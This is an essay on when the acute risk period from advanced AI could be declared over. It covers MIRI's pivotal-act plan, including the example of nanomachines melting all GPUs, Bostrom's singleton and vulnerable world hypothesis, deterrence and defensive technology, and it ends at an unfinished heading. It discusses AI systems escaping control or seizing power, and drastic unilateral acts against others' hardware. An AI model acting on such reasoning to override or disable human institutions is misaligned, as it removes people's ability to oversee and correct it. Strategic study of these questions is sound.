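# When the acute risk period from advanced AI could be declared over

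## What it means for the acute risk period to end

In AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI from doing large-scale harm, the acute risk period is the time during which some actor could cause an existential catastrophe with advanced AI and nothing reliably prevents it. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The actor could be a government, a company, a terrorist group, or an AI system that has escaped its makers' control. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, used the phrase in a 2017 strategy document, in which a calmer "stable period" follows the acute one.

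Most of the worry is about AI above a certain level of ability. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, a definition close to that of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025). An AI system is aligned if it reliably pursues what its designers or users intend. Some people fear that a company or a state will build superintelligence before anyone knows how to align it. Others fear that a system will do exactly what its user intends, and that the user will intend something terrible.

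Nobody can measure how large the danger is. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, says in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) that an AI takeover would be something like a coin flip if people built AI as fast and easily as they could. Both estimates are judgements, and they aren't directly comparable, because Irving's is about everyone dying on the world's current path and Christiano's is about AI systems seizing power on a reckless one. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who wrote *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk, told the interviewer Andy Fitch that pinning down a 1% chance might take a thousand trials, and an existential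 catastrophe allows no second trial. A probability therefore gives little help in deciding when the danger is over unless its author also explains what would lower it.

### Why anyone expects it to end

Ord compares humanity's situation to walking along a narrow ledge with a drop on one side. He dates the start of this period to the atomic bomb, when the danger humanity posed to itself overtook the natural risks it had always faced, such as asteroids. He told Fitch that he thinks this is the most dangerous period humanity will ever go through. He reasons that humanity's power has grown faster than its wisdom to handle it, but that its wisdom could catch up.

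For AI the argument is narrower and depends on the order in which people gain two abilities. One is the ability to build AI that could destroy the world. The other is the ability to make such AI safe, or to stop everyone from building the unsafe kind. If the second ability comes later, the acute risk period is the gap between them, and it ends when the second arrives. There is also hope that the world will be safer after the gap than it was before. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) expects that an aligned superintelligence could help people avoid wars and counter new bioweapons, so dangers unrelated to AI would shrink as well.

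The weak point in this picture is that a gap between danger and safety can reopen. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne grant that smarter AI may help people make AI safer, but they expect the rates at which danger and safety grow to fluctuate, with danger sometimes growing faster. They also doubt that safety would last, because they think researchers will keep making AI systems more powerful as long as the systems stay safe. A researcher who accepts this can still believe in an acute risk period, but will find it harder to say what would mark its end.

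### What depends on the end

An exit condition is a stated condition that, once met, would justify declaring the acute risk period over. Several practical decisions depend on having one. A government that halts frontier development (the training of AI systems more capable than any that exist) must eventually decide whether to let it resume. A government that takes on emergency powers, over computer chips for instance, must decide when to give them up. Decisions about money and staff also depend on an exit condition. Anthropic, a leading AI company, has moved dozens of engineers from extending its models' abilities to safety, monitoring and related work, and more than 100 others are on their way, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Without a stated condition, nobody can tell when those engineers should return to their previous work.

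Keeping the safeguards permanently could do harm. Bostrom points out that 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes that a well-behaved superintelligence might remove. Even someone who finds his hopes for medicine extravagant can accept that some people would die because of a permanent halt. Emergency powers with no end could also lead to permanent tyranny, which Ord counts as an existential catastrophe.

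People who say the danger is over may mean any of three things. The first is that the danger has passed, because its source is gone or the risky event is behind us, so the safeguards can be removed. The second is that somebody is containing the danger, so its source remains and the safeguards have to stay. The third is that the future will be good.

The end of the acute risk period does not settle whether the future will be good. The research group Convergence Analysis says that what it calls an endgame, a state in which existential risk from AI is negligible, only keeps open the possibility that people will flourish. But whether the risk has ended and whether the future is good are not entirely separate questions, because the definition of existential catastrophe includes a judgement about which futures count as failures. Cappelen and colleagues count as failure both the near-extinction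 of humanity and a world in which humans can no longer make meaningful choices, but not a world in which AI systems hold political control and leave people a good deal of freedom in their private lives. Someone who regards permanent rule by machines as the loss of most of what humanity could have been would say that the catastrophe had already happened in that last world.

The difference between a danger that has passed and one that somebody is containing matters most for policy, and it is surprisingly hard to find a case of the danger simply passing. Cappelen and colleagues describe four ways in which humanity could survive powerful AI:

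- Science might hit a barrier, so that dangerous AI never arrives. This would need no upkeep.
- Humanity might ban the research. The ban would have to hold for thousands of years, and the authors note that no technology which people abandoned after an accident offers a precedent on that scale.
- AI systems might turn out to have goals that give them no reason to destroy anyone. Even then, if the first such systems were indifferent to humans and of no use to them, the laboratories would go back to work and build others.
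- People might detect and disable every dangerous system, which is containment by definition.

So on their account, three of the four ways to survive need continuing work. The philosophers' argument covers a very long time span, and someone who cares mostly about the next fifty years may discount it. But it suggests that an announcement that the danger "has passed" deserves more suspicion than one that it is under control.

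### Risks that people run once and risks that accrue

Bostrom's distinction in *Superintelligence* (2014) between the risk of moving into a new state and the risk of staying in one helps explain why. Bostrom called the first a "step risk", but Ord's name for it, "transition risk", is clearer, as recorded in a footnote to *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*. Humanity runs a transition risk once, when it makes the change, while a state risk accrues for as long as the state lasts. The standard example of a state risk, given in the EA Forum wiki entry *State vs. step risk*, is an asteroid strike. If nobody builds a defence, a collision by 2030 is more likely than one by 2029 because there is one more year in which it could happen. The entry names AI as perhaps the clearest case of a transition risk.

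Bostrom recently compared building superintelligence to heart surgery. A patient with advanced heart disease faces a small risk of death every day, and that risk adds up. An operation carries a much larger risk all at once, but a patient who survives it may have many good years. In Bostrom's simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. Launching it therefore raises their life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where x is the chance that the launch kills everyone. That holds for any x below about 97%. The threshold is this high because the model counts only the lifespans of people alive now. Bostrom leaves the interests of future generations for later work.

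It is easy to picture a finish line for a risk of this kind. The patient wakes up, and the surgeon can tell the family that the operation is over. For a state risk the arithmetic is less friendly. Let h be the annual risk, meaning the chance that a catastrophe happens in a given year if none has happened before (statisticians call it the hazard rate). The chance of getting through one year is 1 − h. If h stays the same, the chance of getting through T years is 1 − h multiplied by itself T times, and so

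chance of catastrophe over T years = 1 − (1 − h)^T

If the annual risk of catastrophe is 1%, the chance of getting through a century without one is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%.

| Annual risk | Over 10 years | Over 100 years | Over 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

If the annual risk falls by a factor of ten, the same total risk takes roughly ten times as long to build up, but the danger doesn't end on any particular day. Convergence Analysis concludes that any non-negligible existential risk makes catastrophe almost certain, given enough time. This is true if the annual risk stays constant or settles at some level above zero, but not if it keeps falling fast enough, as Ord hopes it will.

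Calling the remaining risk "negligible" requires a threshold. Convergence Analysis asks for an expected time to failure of several hundred or several thousand years. If the annual risk is constant, 1,000 years corresponds to a risk of 0.1% a year, or about 10% a century, and 500 years corresponds to about 18% a century. Many people would not call that safe. Whether the period is over therefore depends in large part on which threshold people choose.

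Whether advanced AI is a transition risk depends on whether there is one transition or a long series of them. Bostrom concedes in a footnote that there may be no single moment of launch, only a continuous process of advances and deployments, though he expects his main points to carry over. They may carry over for the timing of a launch, but the concession matters a great deal for the question of when the danger ends. Suppose that each new generation of AI is a separate transition with a 2% chance of catastrophe. After 20 generations the total risk is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. This is the formula for state risk, with generations in place of years, so the risk stops accumulating only if new generations stop coming or each one is much safer than the last.

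A government could be right to lift a halt on AI development and still be wrong to declare the acute risk period over. Bostrom cites a 2021 model by Binder in which the best time to launch superintelligence is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the background annual risk. If that risk is 0.1% a year, waiting another year is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a safe launch by more than about a thousandth of its current value. Beyond that point, waiting does more harm than good, even though the launch may still be very dangerous. Christiano would probably slow down now, until developers have the security, governance and risk management to slow down later, when it matters. That slowdown would also end with the danger still ahead.

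### Where matters stand in December 2026

By early December 2026 no government or leading laboratory appears to have named a condition on which the danger from AI would be over. The laboratories have instead offered conditions for taking the next step. On 30 November Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, announced that the company would delay pre-training its next model, the first and most expensive stage of building it, from November to January. After training any model that advances the frontier, it will also wait 14 days before using that model in research on more capable ones, as Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports. Amodei will extend the delay if security has not improved enough by January, according to UA.News. On the same day Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, which had paused much of its own training in September, proposed limits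 on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, with safeguards in place before each new threshold. Amodei still holds that a complete pause in AI development is "infeasible and undesirable", and that Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replied for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Since the United States leads China by far less than that, he thinks it would probably take an international agreement as well.

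### Six proposed answers

Researchers outside the laboratories have been more willing to say what the end would be, and they disagree:

- In MIRI's 2017 plan, the period ends when someone uses an early AGI for a single decisive act, after which nobody can destroy the world with AI.
- On a line of thought that goes back to Bostrom, it ends when the world has a "singleton", one highest decision-making authority that can solve global coordination problems.
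- For Ord, the goal is existential security, a state in which existential risk is low and lasting safeguards keep it low.
- Under MIRI's draft treaty of 2025, states halt frontier development and check that the others have halted too.
- In the AI 2040 plan, a slowdown ends with a handover, in which trusted AI systems take on responsibility for keeping later AI safe.
- Researchers who write about gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence to AI, see no finish line while AI keeps improving.

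## MIRI's 2017 plan: one decisive act, then a stable period

MIRI set out its view of the acute risk period near the end of a fundraising post in December 2017, after the budget. MIRI (2017) began with the outcome it wanted, asked how that outcome would most likely come about, asked the same question about the answer, and kept going until it reached something people could do at the time. The chain has eight steps and runs from the far future back to the present:

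1. Humanity works out what the best long-run future is and brings it about.
2. Before that comes a stable period, in which decision-makers have time to improve their knowledge and judgement, and researchers can solve the full alignment problem for AGI that acts on its own.
3. Before the stable period, the acute risk period has to end.
4. Someone ends it with a "risk-mitigating technology".
5. AGI systems help to develop that technology. They are task-based, meaning that they do a fairly small set of concrete jobs in science and engineering.
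6. For those jobs, developers build a "minimal aligned AGI", which has only the abilities that the jobs require.
7. The developers have a big enough lead to spend a long time on safety, and they understand which part of their system is working on which problem.
8. Earlier still, leading researchers steer towards designs for AGI that are relatively easy to understand and align.

MIRI used the term "strategically adequate" for a project that could manage step 7. Such a project would have strong security, keep its research private and put great weight on alignment. MIRI did not believe any existing project met all its criteria.

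*Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*, by Rob Bensinger of MIRI, explains that the list people call MIRI's plan described what the organisation would be "least surprised to see happen in the world" if things turned out well. That condition matters, because even the most likely way to succeed can be unlikely. MIRI did not intend to build an AGI, and its own research was about step 8. In a footnote, MIRI called other routes to a good outcome less probable but still worth some of the world's effort.

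### Safety first, the choice of a future second

MIRI wanted to end the danger before anyone chose a long-run future, because it thought that nobody could yet say much about what a good one looks like. A group that rushed to settle on one permanently would probably choose wrongly, and then make further mistakes in carrying it out. If AGI might cause an existential catastrophe within a few decades, everyone has to make decisions in a hurry, so MIRI would remove that time pressure first and let people deliberate afterwards. Toby Ord's "long reflection" is a similar idea.

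This is a fairly modest condition for ending the acute risk period. People who disagree about religion, or about whether humanity should settle other planets, can still agree that nobody can destroy the world with AGI any more. But MIRI didn't say how long the stable period would last or give a test for recognizing it.

Solving alignment in theory would not end the acute risk period. Knowledge of how to align a system belongs to the last three steps of the chain. Someone would still have to build the aligned AGI, use it to develop a technology, and use that technology to take away everyone else's ability to destroy the world. Even if every laboratory knew how to align AGI, the world would still be in danger if one of them ignored that knowledge. The period could end before researchers solve alignment completely, because the AGI that ends it only has to be safe enough for a limited job. MIRI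 left the hardest version of the problem, AGI that acts on its own, for the stable period.

At least two readers misread "minimal aligned AGI" as "minimally aligned AGI" and thought MIRI was telling developers to do a little safety work and then press ahead. Bensinger replied that developers should make alignment their top priority and also keep the system's abilities to a minimum, because every ability they have to align adds difficulty and another way to fail. The system should still work, or fail harmlessly, if it turned out much smarter than its makers intended. A reader asked whether developers could leave part of the problem unsolved and run the system at a small scale, where they expected it to behave. The reply was that developers who have to rely heavily on this are "probably in a really bad state". A better system would not look for solutions to problems that its makers don't want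 solved.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, later set a much lower bar. In *AGI Ruin* he wrote that he would accept an AGI that did the decisive engineering job with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thought developers were on course to kill everyone, and if so, those odds are a large improvement. Accepting them will seem monstrous to someone who thinks humanity is fairly likely to survive anyway. Much of the dispute about the plan comes from this disagreement about what happens if nobody carries it out.

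### The pivotal act

People around MIRI call the single decisive act that would end the acute risk period a "pivotal act". Yudkowsky explained why he thought humanity needed one in a written conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo in September 2021. He expected that just after somebody built AGI that could grow dangerously superhuman, there would be at best a window of 3 months to 2 years in which very few actors had such an AGI and could all choose not to scale it up. This assumed that people had already resolved many social difficulties. After that window, he expected that too many actors would have the code, and one of them would turn up the AGI's intelligence until it destroyed the world.

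Somebody therefore has to use the window to do something that still protects the world after the window closes. Yudkowsky thought this required an AGI, because if humans could do it unaided, they could do it now. He did not think cooperation among the leaders could replace it either. In another discussion, he wrote that neither a handful of coordinated projects nor a few major governments could stop someone else from building AGI 3 months or 2 years later, unless those governments were willing to start nuclear wars to prevent it.

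His usual example of a pivotal act is to build self-replicating nanomachines that spread through the open air and melt all GPUs, the chips on which companies train most advanced AI. He would not carry out this act, because the machines would have to operate amid the complications of the real world, and an AGI that could build them safely would need far more alignment work than other acts would require. He told Ngo that he had an easier act in mind, also far outside what is politically acceptable, but did not name it. He could use the GPU example to show how drastic a sufficient act would have to be, and still assure anyone who objected that he didn't plan to do it.

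Ngo suggested a gentler act, in which AI makes progress on alignment faster than humans can. Yudkowsky answered that this would be more dangerous than nanotechnology, because the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. Ngo was less worried, because he saw solving intellectual problems as different from pursuing outcomes in the world. Anyone who hopes to hand safety research over to AI has to agree with Ngo, at least in part.

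Yudkowsky did not disclose his preferred act, so outsiders know what it must achieve but cannot check whether it would succeed. In the discussion under *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), an essay by the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch, one reader granted that MIRI might have a workable plan whose details were too dangerous to publish, but thought an outsider had to give some weight to the possibility of self-delusion.

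### Who would be in charge afterwards

The same reader asked what a team is supposed to do once it has melted the GPUs. Every government would treat the team as an enemy, and countries would rebuild their chip factories and resume AI development with more hostility and more reason to race. To prevent that, the team would need an AI that could defeat all the world's armies, and then it would have to become the government or bring existing governments under its influence. An AI that could do all this safely might be almost as hard to build as a fully aligned one, which the pivotal act was meant to make unnecessary.

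A defender of pivotal acts agreed that melting the GPUs once would not be enough, since somebody would have to stop people from making new ones. He suggested that a team might avoid a war by using AGI for propaganda, or by releasing nanomachines that do little except destroy GPUs and are very hard to eradicate. The reader considered propaganda on that scale another way of becoming a world government, and expected people to design chips the nanomachines would not recognise as GPUs.

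I find the reader's objection the most damaging one for the idea of a finish line. If the danger returns when factories reopen, the acute risk period ends only with a lasting arrangement that keeps them shut, not with the act itself. Whoever runs that arrangement may be tempted to use their power for other things. MIRI's criteria for an adequate project partly address this. They include "trustworthy command" and a commitment to the common good, which Bensinger's post ties to moral humility, meaning that the project would not rush to implement every idea that sounded good. But the criteria describe the kind of people who should be in charge, and give nobody else a way to remove them. The question of whether lasting safety needs a single authority goes back to Bostrom.

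### Critch's case against planning the act

Critch objects to the intention itself, whether or not anyone ever acts on it. If a laboratory plans to forcibly shut down all its competitors through hacking, sabotage or threats, other institutions will not want to work with it. As its staff grows, people will start to suspect each other of disloyalty to the plan. If the laboratory gets a powerful technology, its staff will feel pressure to use it before rivals can defend themselves. The plan will also leak as employees leave, and rivals, fearing for their property and perhaps their safety, will race harder and take more risks.

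Critch also thinks the argument for such a plan has a gap. He agrees that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets every project run, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI. But he doesn't think it follows that the first laboratory to succeed must stop the others itself. Well before building AGI, the laboratory could demonstrate surprising AI abilities to influential outsiders who had not taken the danger seriously, and they could help bring in regulation. Critch does want humanity to have tools for destroying hardware in an emergency, such as non-nuclear devices that emit electromagnetic pulses, but he doesn't want AGI developers to be the ones who plan to build them.

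John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied that demonstrations of danger had not led the world to ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more transmissible or more deadly to study them. He thought a single actor was several orders of magnitude more likely to succeed than a group of governments, even allowing for the reactions Critch described. Yudkowsky told Critch to get gain-of-function research banned first, since that should be vastly simpler. Critch conceded that he might bet on Yudkowsky's side "from outside the universe", but didn't think it was productive to give up on mainstream institutions. About a year later, Wentworth wrote that he should lose some credit for his comment because governments had moved at least marginally closer to stopping AI capabilities work.

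Neither side measured how much the intention to act alone speeds up the race, which is what they disagreed about. Another commenter thought this intention would add little, because companies already had more than enough reason to race. If he is right, Critch's argument is much weaker, though the trouble inside the laboratory would remain.

A related danger is that one laboratory could act by mistake even if all of them mean well. Bensinger advised people to learn about this problem, the "unilateralist's curse", before reading Bensinger and Tallinn, a follow-up to the conversation with Ngo. When several groups can each take a drastic step alone, the step happens if just one of them misjudges it. Suppose that five laboratories each have a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that their AGI is safe enough for a pivotal act, and that their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one goes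 ahead in error is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. If they all relied on the same tests, the chance would be lower, but never below 10%.

### Acts and processes

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch accepts Yudkowsky's claim that no AGI could be weak enough to be harmless and still strong enough to stop all the others. Unlike Yudkowsky, he concludes that no single actor should try. Many states and companies could instead bring about the same result in pieces, which he calls a pivotal process. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes far more secure and a network of pulse emitters shuts down any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. He thinks a process is safer than an act because the world doesn't change all at once, and easier because nobody has to recruit staff who are willing to attack other companies. But he does not predict that humanity will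 manage it.

Yudkowsky asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to a country that refused. He had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how scary such measures are, and he suspected that the immune system sounded milder only because Critch had left it vague. He seems right to me about this example. Spreading the work among many institutions changes who holds the power, which is a real gain, but somebody still has to be able to switch off a computer in a country that objects.

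Bensinger was friendlier to processes. He welcomed the concept and said that if the best option turned out to be a process, people should obviously choose it. But he opposed making pivotal acts a shameful subject, because if one does prove necessary, people who have never felt free to discuss it will have to improvise one at the last minute. He also distinguished the risk an organization creates from the risk the world faces. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Food and Drug Administration banned tests, which lowered the risk that a test would harm someone, but the lack of testing did much more harm. In the same way, a laboratory that refuses to attempt a pivotal act becomes less likely to cause a disaster itself, while the world may become more likely to suffer one. Bensinger expected AGI to destroy the world within a few years of its invention if no pivotal act or process came first.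 He also expected careful projects to be slower than careless ones, so he did not want to burden the careful ones with any step that alignment didn't require.

He preferred a different act to melting GPUs. Developers would use AGI to build fast, accurate simulations of human brains and run thousands of copies of the best thinkers. These copies could watch AGI projects around the world and step in locally before anything dangerous happened. This would destroy much less property, but the acute risk period would be over only for as long as the copies kept watching.

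Another commenter put the chance that a planned pivotal act would be the solution at only 2% to 5%. He traced the disagreement to assumptions about how suddenly AI will improve and how likely doom is. People who expect sudden jumps look for a sudden remedy, while those who expect gradual change look for many small ones. People who are nearly certain of doom are also readier to gamble. Bensinger rejected the idea that a pivotal act is a desperate gamble, comparing it to a specific key for a specific lock.

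### From one act to a worldwide halt

By 2024 MIRI had moved its main effort from alignment research to policy and communications. MIRI (2024) stated its objective as persuading the major powers to shut down frontier development worldwide. As a first step it asked governments and laboratories to install an "off-switch", meaning international controls on computing power and procedures for using them, so that leaders could halt dangerous development if they chose to. MIRI remained pessimistic about politics and expected ordinary legislation to end in weak compromises. It thought policymakers would pass and enforce strong enough laws only if they understood that misaligned superhuman AI would kill everyone, including their own children. It still called persuading governments the most viable path. A draft treaty followed in 2025.

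I think the exit condition has mostly stayed the same since 2017, though the means have changed. The 2017 post required that the danger of someone destroying the world with AGI be gone before anyone settled the long-run future, and a worldwide halt that held would meet that requirement. The 2017 plan relied on a project with a technological lead, using technology that an AGI would help invent. The halt would instead rely on a group of governments, using laws and control over chips, and would come before AGI.

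The change affects what people could do in the stable period. In 2017 MIRI expected humanity to have a working, aligned AGI by then and to solve the rest of the alignment problem at its own pace. In a footnote to the 2024 document, MIRI writes that it still wants humanity to build smarter-than-human systems someday, "but only once we know how to do so safely". People would have to learn this during the halt, without an aligned AGI to help them, and governments would have to maintain the halt until they did.

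## Bostrom's singleton: does lasting safety need a single world authority?

Melting the world's GPUs would end the danger from AI only for as long as somebody stopped people from making new ones, and a worldwide halt to frontier development would also need enforcement. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, described a world in which somebody could enforce such measures permanently. He defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and has effective control over major features of its territory, including taxes and the division of land.

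A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a friendly superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart would each be a singleton. Bostrom also allowed for singletons without a government. If every advanced culture came to accept the same values, he would count the cultures and their shared values as one agency. He would also count a moral code of favouring others who follow it, provided it spread everywhere and coordinated what the world did. Once enough people had adopted such a code and could check on one another, everyone else would have a selfish reason to join. A singleton could leave its inhabitants free to pursue very different goals, as a liberal democracy does, and a machine could enforce a few background rules so discreetly that people hardly noticed it.

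All of these arrangements can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races, in which everyone would be better off if all parties held back but each has a reason not to. Bostrom thought a singleton would more likely than not form eventually, partly because human societies have kept growing, from bands of hunter-gatherers to nation states and international bodies. He offered this as a forecast and thought a singleton could be good, bad or neutral.

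### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Fourteen years later, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom explained why a civilization might not survive without something like a singleton. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) and some grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and it can't put a ball back once it has been drawn.

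To show what a black ball might be like, Bostrom imagines that in 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard discovered how to set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass. A real atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce, but in the imagined world any science student could destroy a city. Governments could close physics departments and confiscate glass and batteries, but pieces of glass would still lie everywhere, and somebody would use them.

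The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless it sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition, in which the world now finds itself, has three parts:

- States have a limited capacity for policing. They can't reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something that more than 99% of people strongly condemn.
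- The world has a limited capacity for global governance. It has no reliable way to make states cooperate when vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have diverse motives. Many want money, power or comfort, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. This is a lower bar than existential catastrophe, so someone could accept the hypothesis without thinking that an invention will end humanity.

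Civilization could be vulnerable in four ways, and AI could plausibly be an example of each:

- Destruction could become so easy that individuals or small groups can cause it, as in the Szilard story. AI that let a few people design a deadly pandemic would have this effect. Bostrom calls this Type 1.
- A few powerful actors could have strong reasons to do something devastating. Bostrom puts a race to superintelligence here, because the leading developer may have to choose between launching an AI before it is safe and losing its lead to somebody who takes greater risks. This is Type 2a.
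- A very large number of people could each do slight damage that adds up to devastation, as in a much worse version of global warming. People might lose control to AI in this way, with each firm or household handing over a little more. This is Type 2b.
- A technology could carry a hidden flaw, so that people who act carefully and in full cooperation destroy themselves by accident. A developer who sincerely but wrongly believes that its superintelligence is aligned could be in this position. This is Type 0.

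Bostrom considers several remedies and finds most of them too weak to work in general. Stopping all technological progress would sacrifice so much that he would count it as itself an existential catastrophe. Censorship fails because somebody will rediscover the secret. Threats of punishment do not deter people who are willing to die.

Changing people's motives would also do little against weapons that individuals can use. Suppose nobody knows whether it would take one destructive person to devastate civilization, or ten, or a hundred, or more, and that each power of ten is equally likely. Halving the number of destructive people then helps only if the number needed lies between the new total and the old one. A factor of two covers about 0.3 of a power of ten, so if the uncertainty spans three to six powers of ten, halving has only a 5% to 10% chance of preventing the catastrophe, which is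 the range Bostrom gives.

That leaves extremely effective policing and strong global governance. Policing deals with destructive individuals, and governance deals with states that race each other or refuse to police their own people. In the most intensive policing Bostrom describes, everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones, while AI software checks what the wearer is doing and alerts officers to anything suspicious. He estimated that at about $140 per person a year, this could cover the whole world for less than 1% of world output. He says almost nothing about the downsides of such powers, because he thinks people already know them, and he does not decide whether the powers would be worth having. He concludes that policing and governance together would stabilize most vulnerabilities. They would not protect against a world authority's own honest mistakes,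 which belong to Type 0.

Bostrom says that a vulnerability closes when people can affordably prevent the damage, or when the world loses the ability to cause it. If neither happens, the world is permanently vulnerable, though it can still be stable if it has left the semi-anarchic condition. In that case, a world government could truthfully announce that it had the danger from AI under control, but not that the danger had passed.

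### The argument that only a singleton is enough

Bostrom regards the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. Someone who wants to show that the acute risk period can end for good only under a singleton needs a stronger argument, along these lines:

1. AI will keep giving actors the ability to cause an existential catastrophe.
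2. As long as several independent actors have that ability, one of them will sooner or later cause the catastrophe, through malice, error or competitive pressure.
3. No arrangement among independent actors can keep the chance of this very low for long.
4. A singleton can keep it very low.
5. Therefore lasting safety requires a singleton.

The philosopher Michael Huemer (2020) argues that almost any technology that can do something great can also do something horrible, depending on who uses it. An aircraft needs a large store of energy to fly, and on 11 September 2001 terrorists used that energy to kill people. An AI system that can work out how to save lives could also work out how to end them. This is a persuasive reason to believe that AI will keep providing dangerous abilities, but it does not show that causing harm will always be easier than protecting against it.

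The number of actors is also uncertain. Training a frontier model now takes so much computing power that few organizations can do it, and inspectors could watch a few hundred buildings without making anyone wear a camera. This may not last. If the price of computing power halves every two and a half years, a policy that makes it ten times as expensive loses its effect in a little over eight years. Better training methods would shorten that time. Inspections limited to large data centres would then have to cover smaller and smaller ones, until they began to resemble the surveillance that Bostrom describes.

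### Twenty developers with a small risk each

Suppose that 20 developers can each build an AI system that could destroy the world, and that each has a 1% chance a year of causing this. If their chances are independent, the probability that all 20 avoid catastrophe for a year is 0.99^20, or about 82%. The annual risk is therefore about 18%, even though each developer is 99% safe in any given year. Over ten years, the risk is about 87%.

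| Developers | Annual risk from each | Combined annual risk | Combined risk over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1% | 18% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 1% | 4.9% | over 99% |
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 63% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 2% | 86% |
| 20 | 0.01% | 0.2% | 18% |

Security therefore needs either very few developers or a very low risk from each. If 20 developers are to pose a combined risk of no more than 0.1% a year, each can pose a risk of only about 0.005% a year, or one in 20,000. Nobody knows how to measure an AI developer's risk that precisely.

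The actual combined risk would be lower if the developers shared the same safety methods and so made the same mistakes, though never below 1%. Differences in how safe the developers are matter more. If 19 developers each have an annual risk of 0.01% and one has 10%, the combined risk is about 10.2%, nearly all of it from the careless one. Regulators would reduce the risk much more by stopping that developer than by making the others safer.

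This supports the claim that many independent actors will sooner or later cause a catastrophe, but it also counts against the claim that a singleton would prevent one. Replacing 20 careless developers with one would reduce the risk, but a single developer with an annual risk of 1% still has a 63% chance of causing a catastrophe within a century. A world authority could take its time because it would not have to race anyone, but it would also have to want to, and to know enough about AI to recognize when a system was unsafe.

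### Deterrence between rival powers

Some people think the world could avoid a catastrophe without any common authority. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a standoff in which each major power would sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate the world through AI. The sabotage could begin with covert cyberattacks on the rival's training runs and escalate to strikes on its data centres. Because every power expects this, none makes the attempt. The paper calls the standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy, and combines it with efforts to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists.

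The threat is believable only if rivals can find out about a project and damage it in time. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) suggest that they could find out, because a superintelligence project would use a great deal of energy and rivals could watch its construction sites, its supply chains and the movements of its researchers. They also suggest that deterrence might fail if a state that expected to fall permanently behind attacked because it mistakenly believed that a cyberattack or a conventional strike wouldn't start a nuclear war. States would have less reason to fear each other if they could agree to hold back, as Katzke and Futerman recommend.

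Deterrence would also have to work every year. If the standoff had a 0.5% annual chance of breaking down into a catastrophic war, the risk over a century would be about 39%. The threat of sabotage would also not deter a small group that did not need a large data centre. Deterrence could give humanity more time, perhaps enough to arrange something better, but a government that relied on it could not declare the acute risk period over.

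### Technology that favours defence

Another approach is to make attacks fail, whoever attempts them. Bostrom's principle of "differential technological development" is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, so that protection arrives before the danger or soon after it. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, has promoted a similar idea called "d/acc", short for defensive accelerationism. The idea appeals to people who distrust central power, because many people can use a defence without anyone in charge of them.

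Pandemics are the easiest case to picture. People discussing *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, considered vaccines and protective equipment as an alternative to mass surveillance. A good respirator blocks an airborne virus even if the wearer doesn't know who released it. If enough people had one and could put it on in time, an engineered virus might no longer threaten civilization. That would close the vulnerability, in Bostrom's terms, without a world government or the wearable surveillance devices he calls "freedom tags".

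It is harder to say what would protect against a misaligned superintelligence the way a respirator protects against a pathogen. Better computer security would help, and so would the ability to switch off infected data centres, as in Critch's "AI immune system". But the attacker would be cleverer than the people who designed the defence, and it could look for a country or company that had not installed it. Bostrom thinks protective technology can buy time but is no solution if destruction has the advantage even at the highest level of technology. Nobody knows whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage with superintelligence. If defenders do, protective technology would be the best route, because safety would not depend on anyone's good behaviour.

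### A treaty among several powers

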